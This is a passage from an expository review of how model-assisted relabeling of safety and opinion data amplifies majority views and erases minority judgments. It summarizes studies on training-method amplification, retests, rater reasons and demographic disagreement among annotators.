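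Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, found something similar in a chain of GPT-2 models whose political bias moved steadily to the right. They tried three remedies for model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow from training on model output. The bias kept growing even when a remedy reduced the collapse. Fluent, diverse text is therefore not evidence that a chain has kept its minority judgments.

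Labels collected in a review interface may not count as fresh either. If raters see the model's suggestion first and tend to confirm it, as Munir and colleagues warn, their labels repeat part of the prior.

### Opinions mixed in known proportions

To measure what training does to a minority opinion, researchers need to know exactly how common it was in the training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*) met this requirement with OpinionQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans.

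They compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans (including people who lean toward either party), college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they kept the questions where the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions about party, 156 about education and 104 about religion. They reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each and set the other half aside to test whether the models generalized.

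Then they made eleven versions of each training set, raising the share of answers preferred by the first group from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 percentage points. The rest were the answers preferred by the second group. The questions and the number of examples stayed the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on these sets, before the models had been trained to follow instructions.

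The training used three common methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives it pairs of answers and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model produce several answers to each prompt, here eight, and reinforces those that score above their average. Liu and colleagues combined these methods into five training paths, all beginning with SFT. In most experiments, they used a balanced mixture until the last stage, so only that stage could introduce a preference.

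They measured agreement as the share of a model's answers that matched the first group, leaving out answers that matched neither group. If 70 percent of the training answers were Democratic and the model agreed with Democrats on 85 percent of the questions, the amplification was 15 points. The table averages their results over the three models, the three pairs of groups and all the unequal mixtures from 10 to 90 percent. A model that always gave the majority's answer would average 25 points.

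| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions that the training covered, the models amplified the majority in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group pair and path. In one case close to the seven-to-three split on the tablets, college graduates supplied 70 percent of the answers used to train Llama with SFT and then DPO, and the model gave the graduates' answer 97 percent of the time. Each minority opinion was the most common answer in a large section of the public, so the models lost disagreement between people, not mistakes. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with different random seeds and prompts, with general task data mixed into the training set,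 and with models that already followed instructions.

Part of the effect comes from recording only the model's most probable answer. Under that scoring, a model that gave the majority's answer a 60 percent probability on every question would count as agreeing with the majority every time. Comparing full probability distributions instead reduced amplification on all five paths, especially SFT, but didn't eliminate it. A labeling pipeline that stores only the top answer will therefore pass on a larger imbalance than one that stores the probabilities.

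The models also differed in how certain they were. After SFT on an evenly divided set, Liu and colleagues measured confidence below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which roughly reflects the even split. DPO followed by GRPO had the least amplification in the table, but its models' confidence was above 0.9, even on questions where their training data was evenly split. A dataset labeled by such a model could have the right overall proportion of each group's answers and still show no disagreement on any single question.

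Something similar happened when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Agreement then followed the training mixture almost exactly, with little or no amplification, and on paths ending in DPO the models even understated the imbalance. But their confidence was close to 1 for every mixture, so reasoning kept the minority's share across the whole set of questions while removing the models' doubt about each one. It is unclear how far this would carry over to a model that reasons freely, because for SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning to fit an answer that had already been chosen.

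### Can later training bring an opinion back?

Liu and colleagues next tried to undo a preference. They took eleven Llama models, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent, and retrained them on new mixtures.

A second round of SFT brought every model back to siding equally with both parties, whatever its starting point, using a mixture between 40 and 60 percent. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and undoing an extreme preference took a clear majority of opposing answers. Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were the hardest to rebalance. When GRPO came last, no mixture could restore balance for 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models. When DPO came last, the numbers were 3 for Llama, 7 for Qwen and 0 for OLMo, so the order of the methods has no consistent effect across models.

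This limits what a developer can expect from fresh human labels. A balanced batch can correct an SFT model but may do very little for one trained with DPO. SFT, with or without DPO after it, is the easiest to correct but has some of the strongest amplification, while the path with the least amplification keeps the most of an earlier preference.

Even a successful correction may be shallow. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that sided with Democrats after two stages of training and removed half of the changes from the second stage. In models that had favored Republicans after the first stage, 59 percent of the Democratic answers flipped to Republican, compared with 1 percent in models that had favored Democrats from the start. Models that give the same labels today might therefore react very differently to the next round of training.

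### Opinions that pass through unrelated labels

A developer might try to protect the next model by leaving contested questions out of its training data. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had Llama models with opposite preferences label 5,000 questions from each of three standard test sets of pronoun puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics, none of which asked for an opinion. They then trained smaller models on the answers and gave those models the survey questions.

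The smaller models picked up their teachers' preferences. Those taught by a model that favored the first group agreed with that group more than those taught by a model that favored the second. This held for every training path, test set, pair of groups and smaller model. It held when the teacher was a Llama model and the smaller model was a Qwen or OLMo model, though the effect was weakest for Qwen. It also held on survey questions that the teachers' training had not covered.

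If this holds for safety labels, the model's view of the tablets answer can still reach the next generation after a strict agreement filter deletes that answer from the dataset. This happened even with teachers whose views weren't extreme. On the party questions covered in their training, teachers on one side agreed with Democrats 70 to 77 percent of the time, and teachers on the other side 22 to 26 percent.

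### From one pipeline to many generations

The experiments did not test whether a minority opinion would disappear if the 70-to-97 result were repeated over two or three generations. Every opinion training set contained answers from human surveys, and although the smaller models learned from a larger one, none of them labeled data for a successor.

Several results make the extrapolation uncertain, including the difference between covered and uncovered questions. On questions outside the training set, the models leaned in the same direction as their training data but usually less strongly, and the effect leveled off when the mixture was more lopsided than about 70 to 30. Amplification along a chain may therefore depend on whether each model relabels its own training items or new ones. The Qwen team's models corrected safety data they had not been trained on, which is closer to the uncovered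 condition, although two halves of a safety dataset probably resemble each other more than two survey questions do.

A chain with a fixed prior should drift toward the same answer whichever group supplies most of the training data. Liu and colleagues' models instead moved toward whichever group was in the majority, so in a single pipeline, the composition of the data had more influence than any leaning the models began with. The researchers couldn't measure that leaning directly because, before training, the models chose the first option listed for at least 94.9 percent of the questions, which reflects the format and not an opinion. A single pipeline also can't show whether, over many generations, a weak prior would take over once the human answers are gone or the majority would become unanimous before the prior has any visible effect.

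Theory about recommendation systems suggests that, as relabeling continues, judgments made by only a few raters could disappear first. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, analyzed systems that retrain on users' choices after users have started following the systems' suggestions. They found that the recommendations can become concentrated on fewer products over time and that rarely chosen products can disappear first. In a chain of relabeling, a mistake and a considered objection would be equally likely to disappear this way if each appeared only once.

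## Can a slip be told apart from a considered minority judgment?

A developer who wants relabeling to remove mistakes and keep sincere objections has to tell the two apart. The labels alone don't contain the information needed to do this, however many raters the developer hires. Developers can get part of that information by running a retest, in which the same rater labels the same item again after a delay, and by asking raters for their reasons.

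### One label per rater is not enough

Suppose two groups of 1,000 raters each label the tablets answer once. In the first group, everyone would call the answer "acceptable" on reflection, but each rater has a 30 percent chance of slipping. In the second, nobody slips, but 300 people sincerely object to deceiving the father. Both groups produce about 700 "acceptable" and 300 "harmful" labels. With 10,000 raters in each group, the percentages would be more precise, but the groups would still look the same. The labels on a single item therefore can't distinguish slips from sincere dissent, though patterns across many items can offer clues, such as whether the dissenters belong to one subgroup or highlight the same words.

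An analyst therefore has to decide, before looking at the data, how to treat a split among raters. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give the example of a platform whose raters disagree about whether a post is "dehumanizing". One reasonable analyst can hold that the platform's policy settles the answer, so the disagreement only shows that the post is hard to judge, while another can hold that a post is somewhat dehumanizing if 60 percent of raters think so and very dehumanizing if 90 percent do.

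Adding a model as one more rater doesn't help, as an example from Resnick and colleagues shows. Suppose the human labels are right for 90 percent of items. A classifier that is always right will match the labels on 90 percent of items. A classifier that is right on only 80 percent will also match them on 90 percent if it repeats every human mistake and makes its own on another 10 percent. A safety model trained on similar labels could easily share the raters' mistakes, so its agreement with the majority is weak evidence that the minority slipped.

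### Rare cases look like mistakes

A model that learns from the labels has the same problem with unusual items. Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a model may have to memorize the labels of single examples to predict as well as possible. A model has memorized a label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably wouldn't have otherwise. Many datasets have a "long tail", meaning that a large share of their examples belong to kinds that are each very rare. Memorization also preserves wrong labels, but ignoring every example that contradicts the ones around it could discard correct labels for these rare kinds.

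Suppose there are 2,000 rare kinds of medication question, each making up one in 20,000 of all questions, or 10 percent together. In a dataset of 20,000 questions, about 740 of these kinds will appear exactly once. If one of those single examples is labeled "harmful" and all similar questions are labeled "acceptable", the dataset has no second example of that kind to help show whether the rater slipped or the case has a detail that changes the answer, such as a father who keeps spitting the tablets out. A model that ignores all such examples may be wrong on those 740 kinds, which make up nearly 4 percent of all questions.

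According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, mislabeled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), another survey, cites experiments in which neural networks failed to distinguish noisy examples from atypical ones. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimated how much individual training examples affected accuracy on individual test examples, and found that memorization significantly improved accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

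This argument is about rare cases, not rare opinions about common cases. It applies to dissent when a rater objects because of a detail that sets the case apart, which the other raters may have missed. It also limits only what a model can infer from a finished dataset, so a developer who can still reach the raters has other options.

### What a second label adds

Suppose the developer asks both groups to label the tablets answer again a few months later. In the group with 300 sincere objectors, everyone repeats their first label. In the group where everyone sometimes slips, a rater says "acceptable" twice with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and "harmful" twice with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so 58 percent of raters repeat their label.

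Real panels will probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 72 percent of raters repeat their label. Let d be the share of steady dissenters and e the slip rate, which is the same for everyone. Then:

share of "harmful" labels = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = 0.30

share of raters who repeat their label = (1 − e)² + e² = 0.72

The second equation gives a slip rate of about one in six, and the first then gives 20 percent steady dissenters. Of the "harmful" labels, 44 percent are slips by people who find the answer acceptable, and the rest come from people who consider it harmful.

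| What the raters are like | "Harmful" labels in the first round | Raters who give the same label twice | Of those who first said "harmful", share who say it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree, but slip 30% of the time | 30% | 58% | 30% |
| 20% dissent, and everyone slips one time in six | 30% | 72% | 54% |
| 30% dissent, and nobody slips | 30% | 100% | 100% |

The retest also helps show which individual raters are steady dissenters. In the mixed panel, a rater who says "harmful" once has a 56 percent chance of being one. The chance rises to 86 percent if they say it twice and 97 percent if they say it three times.

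The calculation assumes that raters don't remember their first answer. If everyone agrees but slips 30 percent of the time, and a third of raters remember what they said and repeat it, the retest rate is also 72 percent, and the developer will infer a 20 percent minority that doesn't exist. The calculation also assumes that a slip in one round doesn't make the same slip more likely in the next, but a rater who misreads a confusing drug name may well misread it again. Finally, it gives both sides the same slip rate, though a third round of labels would let a team estimate two separate rates.

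It also assumes that every rater has a settled view. Someone who is torn about the tablets, and would say "harmful" on three days out of ten, produces the same record as someone who is careless three times out of ten. A low retest rate shows that the labels are unstable, but the cause may be the item itself rather than carelessness.

Ten raters are too few for this test. About six would repeat their label in the first row of the table and seven in the second, and chance could easily produce that difference. A team could collect 200 retests by pooling similar items, and the gap between 58 and 72 percent would then be about four times the standard error.

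### What retests have found

Researchers rarely retest their raters. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of research on language processing and found only 56 that reported how consistent raters were with themselves (cited in Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026, *Data Annotation as Measurement*). Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects, and one asked, "check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done." Abercrombie and colleagues expect that retests could distinguish subjective disagreement from random error, but researchers have not agreed on a method, or even on how long to wait before asking again.

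This matters to raters too. Harvey and colleagues describe earlier research on managers who often treated every label with low agreement as an error and refused to pay large numbers of people for their work, although disagreement on that scale probably meant the task was unclear.

The few available retests give different pictures. Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, asked people how confident they were, from 0 to 100 percent, that a still image came from a video of a particular event, such as a wedding. Five months later, five of the raters scored 60 of their images again. Their two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different raters. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rank the images identically, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

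Two raters with identical views would have reached only about 0.79, because that is about how well each rater's repeat ratings matched their own first ones. Roughly two thirds of the gap between 0.673 and perfect agreement would therefore exist even if all the raters thought alike, and the rest suggests lasting differences between people. Sanders and colleagues had screened out careless raters, and the retest was small, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

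Raters were also fairly steady in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which had them score pairs of responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order, their scores changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the question. Different raters agreed well about the form of the responses, with a correlation of 0.688, but only moderately about their meaning, at 0.445. This looks like stable disagreement, although the average change could also be small because most scores were close together. Similarly, in the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, disagreement came mainly from the stable tendencies of individual raters and from pairs of raters who consistently agreed or diverged.

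*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) found the opposite pattern. Three people scored 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). In 220 texts, one person's score was more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. Four months later, two of the three rescored these texts, along with 30 others for comparison. Their new scores agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.678) than with their own first scores (0.579 and 0.419).

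This is roughly what one would expect if many of the extreme first scores were accidents, since steady dissenters would have repeated their scores and the two raters would have stayed far apart. But the team picked these texts because the first scores diverged, which gave it the least typical judgments in the dataset, so any new scores were likely to be closer together. Over all 1,000 texts, the same two raters had a first-round correlation of 0.627, so the second look mostly returned them to their usual level of agreement. The rater who didn't return had scored 625 of the 1,000 texts at exactly 0 or 100, and nobody knows whether they would have repeated those scores.

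In interviews after the retest, both raters recognized some of the texts but didn't remember how they had scored them, which supports one of the assumptions behind the arithmetic. One rater also described starting to look for signs of objectivity after several subjective texts in a row, and scoring the next text lower. This source of instability is neither carelessness nor a change of opinion. Asking people how sure they were would not have replaced the retest, because their stated certainty was almost unrelated to how much they disagreed.

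### Asking raters for their reasons

A retest can show that a rater will repeat the label "harmful", but not whether the rater objects to the deception or has mistaken the tablets for sedatives. To find that out, the developer has to ask the rater. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a procedure for telling such cases apart and tested it on a language task in which raters read two statements and decide whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open.

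Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 500 items on which earlier raters had disagreed and gave them to four people with training in linguistics. In the first round, each person chose one or more labels for each item and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and reasons for each item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers count a label as an error only if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason for it. One rater can therefore keep a label from being counted as an error, which protects minority readings much better than a vote does.

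In one item, the first statement was about Jesuits who made little effort to convert people in Asia, and the second was that they had helped to convert them. Three raters said that the first made the second false. The fourth gave both that answer and the opposite one. The reason given for the opposite answer was that both statements suggest "the speaker does not understand", which has nothing to do with Jesuits and may belong to another item. All four raters rejected this reason, including the one who wrote it. A vote would also have removed the label, but the written reason shows why the label was wrong.

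The table shows what happened to all 500 items. The agreement measure is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Stage | Labels with reasons | Different labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Without those that their own writers rejected | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Without those that fewer than two of the other three raters accepted | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

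When annotators reviewed the reasons they had written, they stood by 89 percent of them. If every item needs at least one label, their withdrawals removed about a third of the labels beyond that minimum, so most of the variation in this dataset remained. But the withdrawn reasons were spread across 188 of the 500 items.

The higher agreement in the last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks, because filtering labels by what other raters accept is still a vote, though a better-informed one. The filter removed nearly two thirds of the extra labels, including many that their writers still defended. Of the 153 rejected reasons for the "leaves it open" label, 92 still had their writers' support and failed only because other raters rejected them. Some of those were probably bad reasons, but others may be the considered dissent that a developer should want to keep.

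The four raters also had different habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which analyzes the same data, reports that one chose "leaves it open" most often and another chose "makes it false" most often. The project's proportions can't be transferred to safety labels because it selected contested language items. No comparable numbers exist for how many minority safety labels raters would withdraw.

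### Can a model do the checking?

The procedure requires two rounds of human work, so an obvious shortcut is to let a model find the errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had several methods each rank the first round's 878 different labels from most to least suspicious, then counted how many of the top 100 the raters themselves had withdrawn.

| What ranked the labels | Withdrawn labels in the top 100 |
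|---|---|
| Chance | 15 |
| GPT-3.5, reading the reasons | 21 |
| How hard a small model found each label to learn | 24 |
| GPT-4, reading the reasons | 46 |
| How few of the four raters chose the label | 42 |
| How few of the other raters accepted the reasons | 47 |

GPT-4 did about as well as human colleagues on this measure, though over the whole ranking it did worse than a simple count of the four raters' labels. Its top 100 included at most 11 valid labels on items with only one valid answer, so at least 43 were valid labels on items where people reasonably disagreed. A developer who deleted the top 100 would have removed about as many legitimate judgments as mistakes. The human colleagues had the same difficulty, so a better model may not solve the problem. An outsider can judge whether a rater's reason is good, but that doesn't show whether the rater still believes it.

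*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used models for both rounds. Four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, wrote reasons for the possible labels on the same 500 items, then scored how well each reason supported its label. The instructions let them skip any label they couldn't justify, but three of the four wrote reasons for all three labels on essentially every item. The human raters had given reasons for an average of 1.76 labels per item.

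The scoring round removed some of this excess. Models gave reasons high scores when shown them one at a time and lower scores when shown several together. Most were close to chance at detecting errors. The best was the larger Llama model when given the reasons from all four models. People had withdrawn 31 of the 100 labels it ranked as most likely to be errors.

Zuo and colleagues also tested how cleaning labels affects the models trained on them. They trained two small models on the human labels and measured how well the models predicted the answers of 100 crowd workers on other items, using F1 and the distance between the predicted and actual label distributions (lower is better). Removing the labels that a model had flagged raised F1 in all 24 combinations they tried, but reduced the distance in only one. Similarly, in relabeling chains, a classifier becomes better at predicting the main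 answer but worse at representing the disagreement.

Removing the labels that people had withdrawn worsened both measures. For one of the small models, F1 fell from 0.584 to 0.550, and the distance between distributions rose from 0.170 to 0.251. Zuo and colleagues did not expect this, and they emphasize that the model's cleaning did better than the human cleaning. This doesn't show that the models found more genuine errors, because the 100 crowd workers also slip, so part of what the small models had to predict was noise. The training data also gave equal weight to each label on an item, so removing one of two labels turned a fifty-fifty item into a certain one. Zuo and colleagues warn that model-written judgments can carry social and cultural biases and marginalize minority perspectives, and they suggest keeping low-scoring labels as ambiguous cases for review.

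A different approach is to use people to find out how much of a model's error comes from the task. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with four education tasks with ordered labels, such as rating a sentence's grammar on a four-point scale. They recruited two graduate students who hadn't helped to write the reference labels and gave them the same instructions as the model. If careful newcomers also disagree with the reference labels, the task itself is probably unclear.

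Their formula splits the model's error rate m into a part due to the task, hm/(h + m), where h is the newcomers' error rate, and a remainder due to the model. If newcomers get 10 percent of labels wrong and the model gets 40 percent wrong, the formula attributes 8 points to the task and 32 to the model. Xu and colleagues calculated this separately for labels that were one step off and labels that were further away. When they replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-5, the task's part changed by less than one point on every task, and almost all the improvement came from the model's part. They concluded that better models don't remove the ambiguity in a task.

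The conclusion is plausible, but the formula builds in some of that stability. In the example, a better model that misses 30 percent would still have 7.5 points assigned to the task. The formula also uses only error rates, so it doesn't check whether people and the model get the same items wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on trustworthy reference labels. Each newcomer also labeled only 40 items per task. For the tablets, if two new raters also disagreed, that would show that the original panel wasn't unusually careless. The developer would still have to find out whether the raters disagreed about the rule or about the morality of deceiving the father.

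### Steady mistakes, invented reasons and changed minds

A rater can be wrong in the same way every time. When Gailit and colleagues had GPT-5 score the Estonian texts in three separate runs, the runs correlated at about 0.98, far above what any of their human raters achieved. But GPT-5 gave high subjectivity scores to news stories that consisted mostly of quotations. The human raters seem to have understood that a journalist who quotes an opinion doesn't necessarily share it, and in one case their average score differed from GPT-5's by 70 points. A developer who went by retests alone would have chosen GPT-5 as the best rater on the project. The GLM-5.1 reruns in DT-Guard likewise measured only how consistent the model was.

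Asking raters for reasons can expose mistakes they would make consistently. The DICES raters who marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said would probably have done so again, but a one-sentence reason would have shown that they were judging the wrong speaker. One of the Estonian raters had a private rule that a text meant to sell something is more subjective, even without subjective words. Once the team knew about the rule, it could decide whether the instructions allowed it. Reasons can also show that an item doesn't contain enough information, which Harvey and colleagues call impossibility. If a rater writes "I can't tell whether the father understands what the tablets are for", the team should add that detail and ask again.

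But people can invent reasons after the fact, and EVADE shows how easily models can produce a respectable argument for any label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues reduced this risk by having annotators give their reasons together with their labels. However, asking for reasons may change the judgment. Gailit and colleagues discouraged their raters from explaining their scores, because they wanted an overall impression and thought that explanations would draw attention to familiar cues such as subjective adjectives.

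One way to check a reason is to change the detail it depends on. If a rater objects to the tablets answer because of the deception, the objection should disappear in a version where the father knows the tablets are in his food and agrees to it. A rater who still says "harmful" either has another reason or never had one. This check doesn't require raters to explain their moral judgments well, and people who can't may still hold those judgments consistently.

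Changed minds are harder to deal with, because they show up in a retest as inconsistency. Raters learn from the work, and one researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said that a rater's understanding of the concept changes over the course of a project. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a study suited to detecting such changes, in which raters labeled the same texts before and after the main task. If labels change only because of independent slips, about as many raters should move from "harmful" to "acceptable" as the other way. In a panel of 100 raters who all hold the same view and slip 30 percent of the time, about 21 would move in each direction. If 30 move one way and 5 the other, the group has probably changed its view rather than slipped the first time.

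In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' procedure, raters saw everyone else's reasons before they judged their own. A rater who withdrew a label may have noticed a mistake, seen a better argument, or given way to the majority. In one item, a rater withdrew a label that two of the other three found reasonable. A team could separate these possibilities with a blind retest before showing anyone the others' reasons. Labels that raters drop in the blind round may be slips, and those they drop only after reading the others' reasons may reflect persuasion.

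Each of the four raters spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, a total of 164 hours for 500 short items, or about 20 minutes of rater time per item. At that rate, the 1.19 million examples in Qwen3Guard's training set would take about 390,000 hours. A developer can therefore run these tests only on a sample, most sensibly on items where the original raters split. From that sample, the developer can estimate roughly how much of the dissent on medication questions is steady and reasoned, but can't tell which of the "harmful" labels outside it to keep.

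## Does the dissent follow a pattern, or is it scattered?

When a developer can retest only a sample of the labels, the pattern of minority judgments in the rest offers a clue, without further testing, to whether they are slips or differences in values. Slips should be scattered, because hitting the wrong button has little to do with what a case is about. Differences in values should follow some feature of the case, such as a deceived patient, or of the rater, such as years spent caring for a parent.

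Suppose raters label 200 medication answers, 20 of which help someone hide medicine in food. A rater who finds all 200 acceptable but accidentally mislabels one in ten will label about 20 of them "harmful", including about two of the hidden-medicine answers. The chance of this rater labeling eight or more of the hidden-medicine answers "harmful" is about 1 in 2,400. A rater who objects to the deception and makes no mistakes will label exactly the 20 hidden-medicine answers "harmful". The two raters use the label about equally often, and might even agree about the tablets answer, but they apply it to very different sets of answers.

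The developer can notice this without knowing about the deception. Two raters who make independent mistakes will both label about two of the 200 answers "harmful", while two who object to the deception will both label 20 of them "harmful".

### The same words and different verdicts

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used it to study where raters disagreed and whether those who disagreed had highlighted the same words.

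Raters split on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these, or 42.6 percent, they chose only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues think that these raters agreed a post was bad but drew the line between offense and hatred in different places. If raters had picked labels at random, between 25 and 33 percent of the split posts would be split this way, depending on whether posts with three different labels count. So the disagreement is only moderately concentrated at this boundary. On the other 545 split posts, at least one rater chose "normal".

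They also found that raters split on 67.9 percent of the posts labeled "offensive", compared with 50.5 percent of "hate speech" posts and 35.5 percent of "normal" ones. This is weaker evidence of a pattern than it looks, because "offensive" is the middle category and a careless rater can err toward either "normal" or "hate speech".

The counts for the three categories add up to 1,924 posts, but the paper gives the size of the test set as 1,892. The published percentages and the result of the significance test both follow from 1,924, so the stated size is probably wrong. The discrepancy doesn't affect the 42.6 percent.

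The highlighted words are better evidence. Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of words that both raters highlighted by the number that at least one highlighted, so two raters who each highlight six words and share three score 0.33. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 73.1 percent scored at least 0.3 and 58.2 percent scored above 0.5. Some highlighted exactly the same words. Pairs who disagreed about the label averaged 0.586, about the same as the 0.568 average for pairs who agreed.

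This makes it unlikely that most of the disagreement came from people who clicked at random, but it is weaker evidence against other mistakes. Almost everyone will highlight a slur in a post, including a rater who skimmed the post and missed that its author was quoting someone else. So will a rater who has misunderstood the definition of hate speech. An ambiguous policy fits the result at least as well as a difference in values does, because raters have to choose their own threshold if the instructions don't set one. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude noise with three raters per post, since a two-to-one split could mean that one person misread the post.

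A more direct test would check whether the same raters consistently take the same side. Someone who reserves "hate speech" for the worst posts should do so across many posts, and 106 raters had each labeled at least 50 posts in the training set. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a model with a separate output for each of these raters, but they averaged the outputs before scoring them, which they concede can hide minority judgments. The averaged model matched the majority label on 54.5 percent of the split posts, compared with 57.9 percent for a model trained on majority labels alone. The difference was larger in their average confidence when they misclassified hate-or-offensive posts, which was 0.71 for the majority-label model and 0.50 for the averaged model. A developer who used the majority-label model to label new data would get confident answers on the kind of post that divides people.

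### How much groups of raters differ

If people's lives shape their judgments, raters with similar backgrounds should agree with each other more than with everyone else. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) designed DICES to allow this comparison. They recruited 123 raters from three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups and had each of them rate all 350 chatbot conversations. They then removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

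When the majority of the remaining raters disagreed with the expert, they usually called a conversation safe that the expert had called unsafe. The majority contradicted the expert label on 34 percent of the 350 conversations, including 30 percent (about 105) where the majority said "safe" and the expert said "unsafe". In those 105, the outvoted raters agreed with the expert. The expert can be wrong too, but a developer who treats minority labels as mistakes would also be discarding the expert's view.

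DICES is less clear about groups. Latine raters agreed with each other most by one measure, and white raters by two others. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits matter more than others. They also say more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items, so the dataset alone doesn't show which kind of disagreement it contains.

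A later dataset, DIVE, measures the differences. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated the harm of about 50 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts, on a five-point scale. Agreement was low, at 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), partly because the researchers had favored images that earlier raters had disagreed on.

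The table shows how likely a rater from the first group was to give a higher harm score than a rater from the second. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Groups compared | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gen Z and Gen X raters | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All these differences were statistically significant but small. If the scores followed bell curves with the same spread, a probability of 0.57 would put the two averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Group membership would then account for about 1.5 percent of the variance in the scores, and the rest would be variation within each group.

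Narrower groups were more cohesive. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.04 for women, 1.12 for Black raters and 1.39 for Black Gen Z raters. But agreement with outsiders is low, and if it is 0.24, a ratio of 1.39 means that agreement within the group is only 0.33.

A third dataset, *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar estimate by a different method. In it, 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model had written versions of each request at graded levels of harm, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained 27.3 percent of the variance in the ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent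 when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher scores, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones.

Results from other datasets fall in the same range. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) reports that traits of this kind explained between 1.4 and 10.6 percent of the variance in several labeling tasks, while differences between the texts explained up to 70 percent. A rater's background is therefore a weak predictor of which label they will choose. The large remainder includes slips, but also individual convictions, different interpretations of the instructions and differences between cases that the researchers didn't measure.

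### Differences that appear on only a few cases

Two groups of raters can differ little on average and still disagree sharply on particular cases. Suppose some raters have looked after a parent with dementia. They agree with everyone else on 190 answers about medication, but they all object to another ten. Those ten involve hidden medicine, and everyone else accepts them. Across all 200 answers, the carers say "harmful" only five percentage points more often, despite the complete disagreement on those ten.

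Rastogi and colleagues looked for cases like these with a simulation. They drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, repeated this 100 times, and kept the images that the group usually rated unsafe and the others usually rated safe. Among the 450 images in the bias category, there were 24 to 28 such images each for South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, or 5 to 6 percent. In each category, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men did not.

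Repeated sampling does less to rule out chance than it seems to. Each image had about 32 ratings, or about six from each ethnic group, so repeated draws of five from those six mostly pick the same people. Comparing the ethnic groups with random groups of the same size would show how many such images to expect by chance.

The relevant group may be the one a case is about. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, studied posts that might demean a particular group. They argue that the judgments of that group's members deserve attention because those members would be harmed and are the most likely to recognize the harm. A typical panel of five raters may include only one member of the group, or none.

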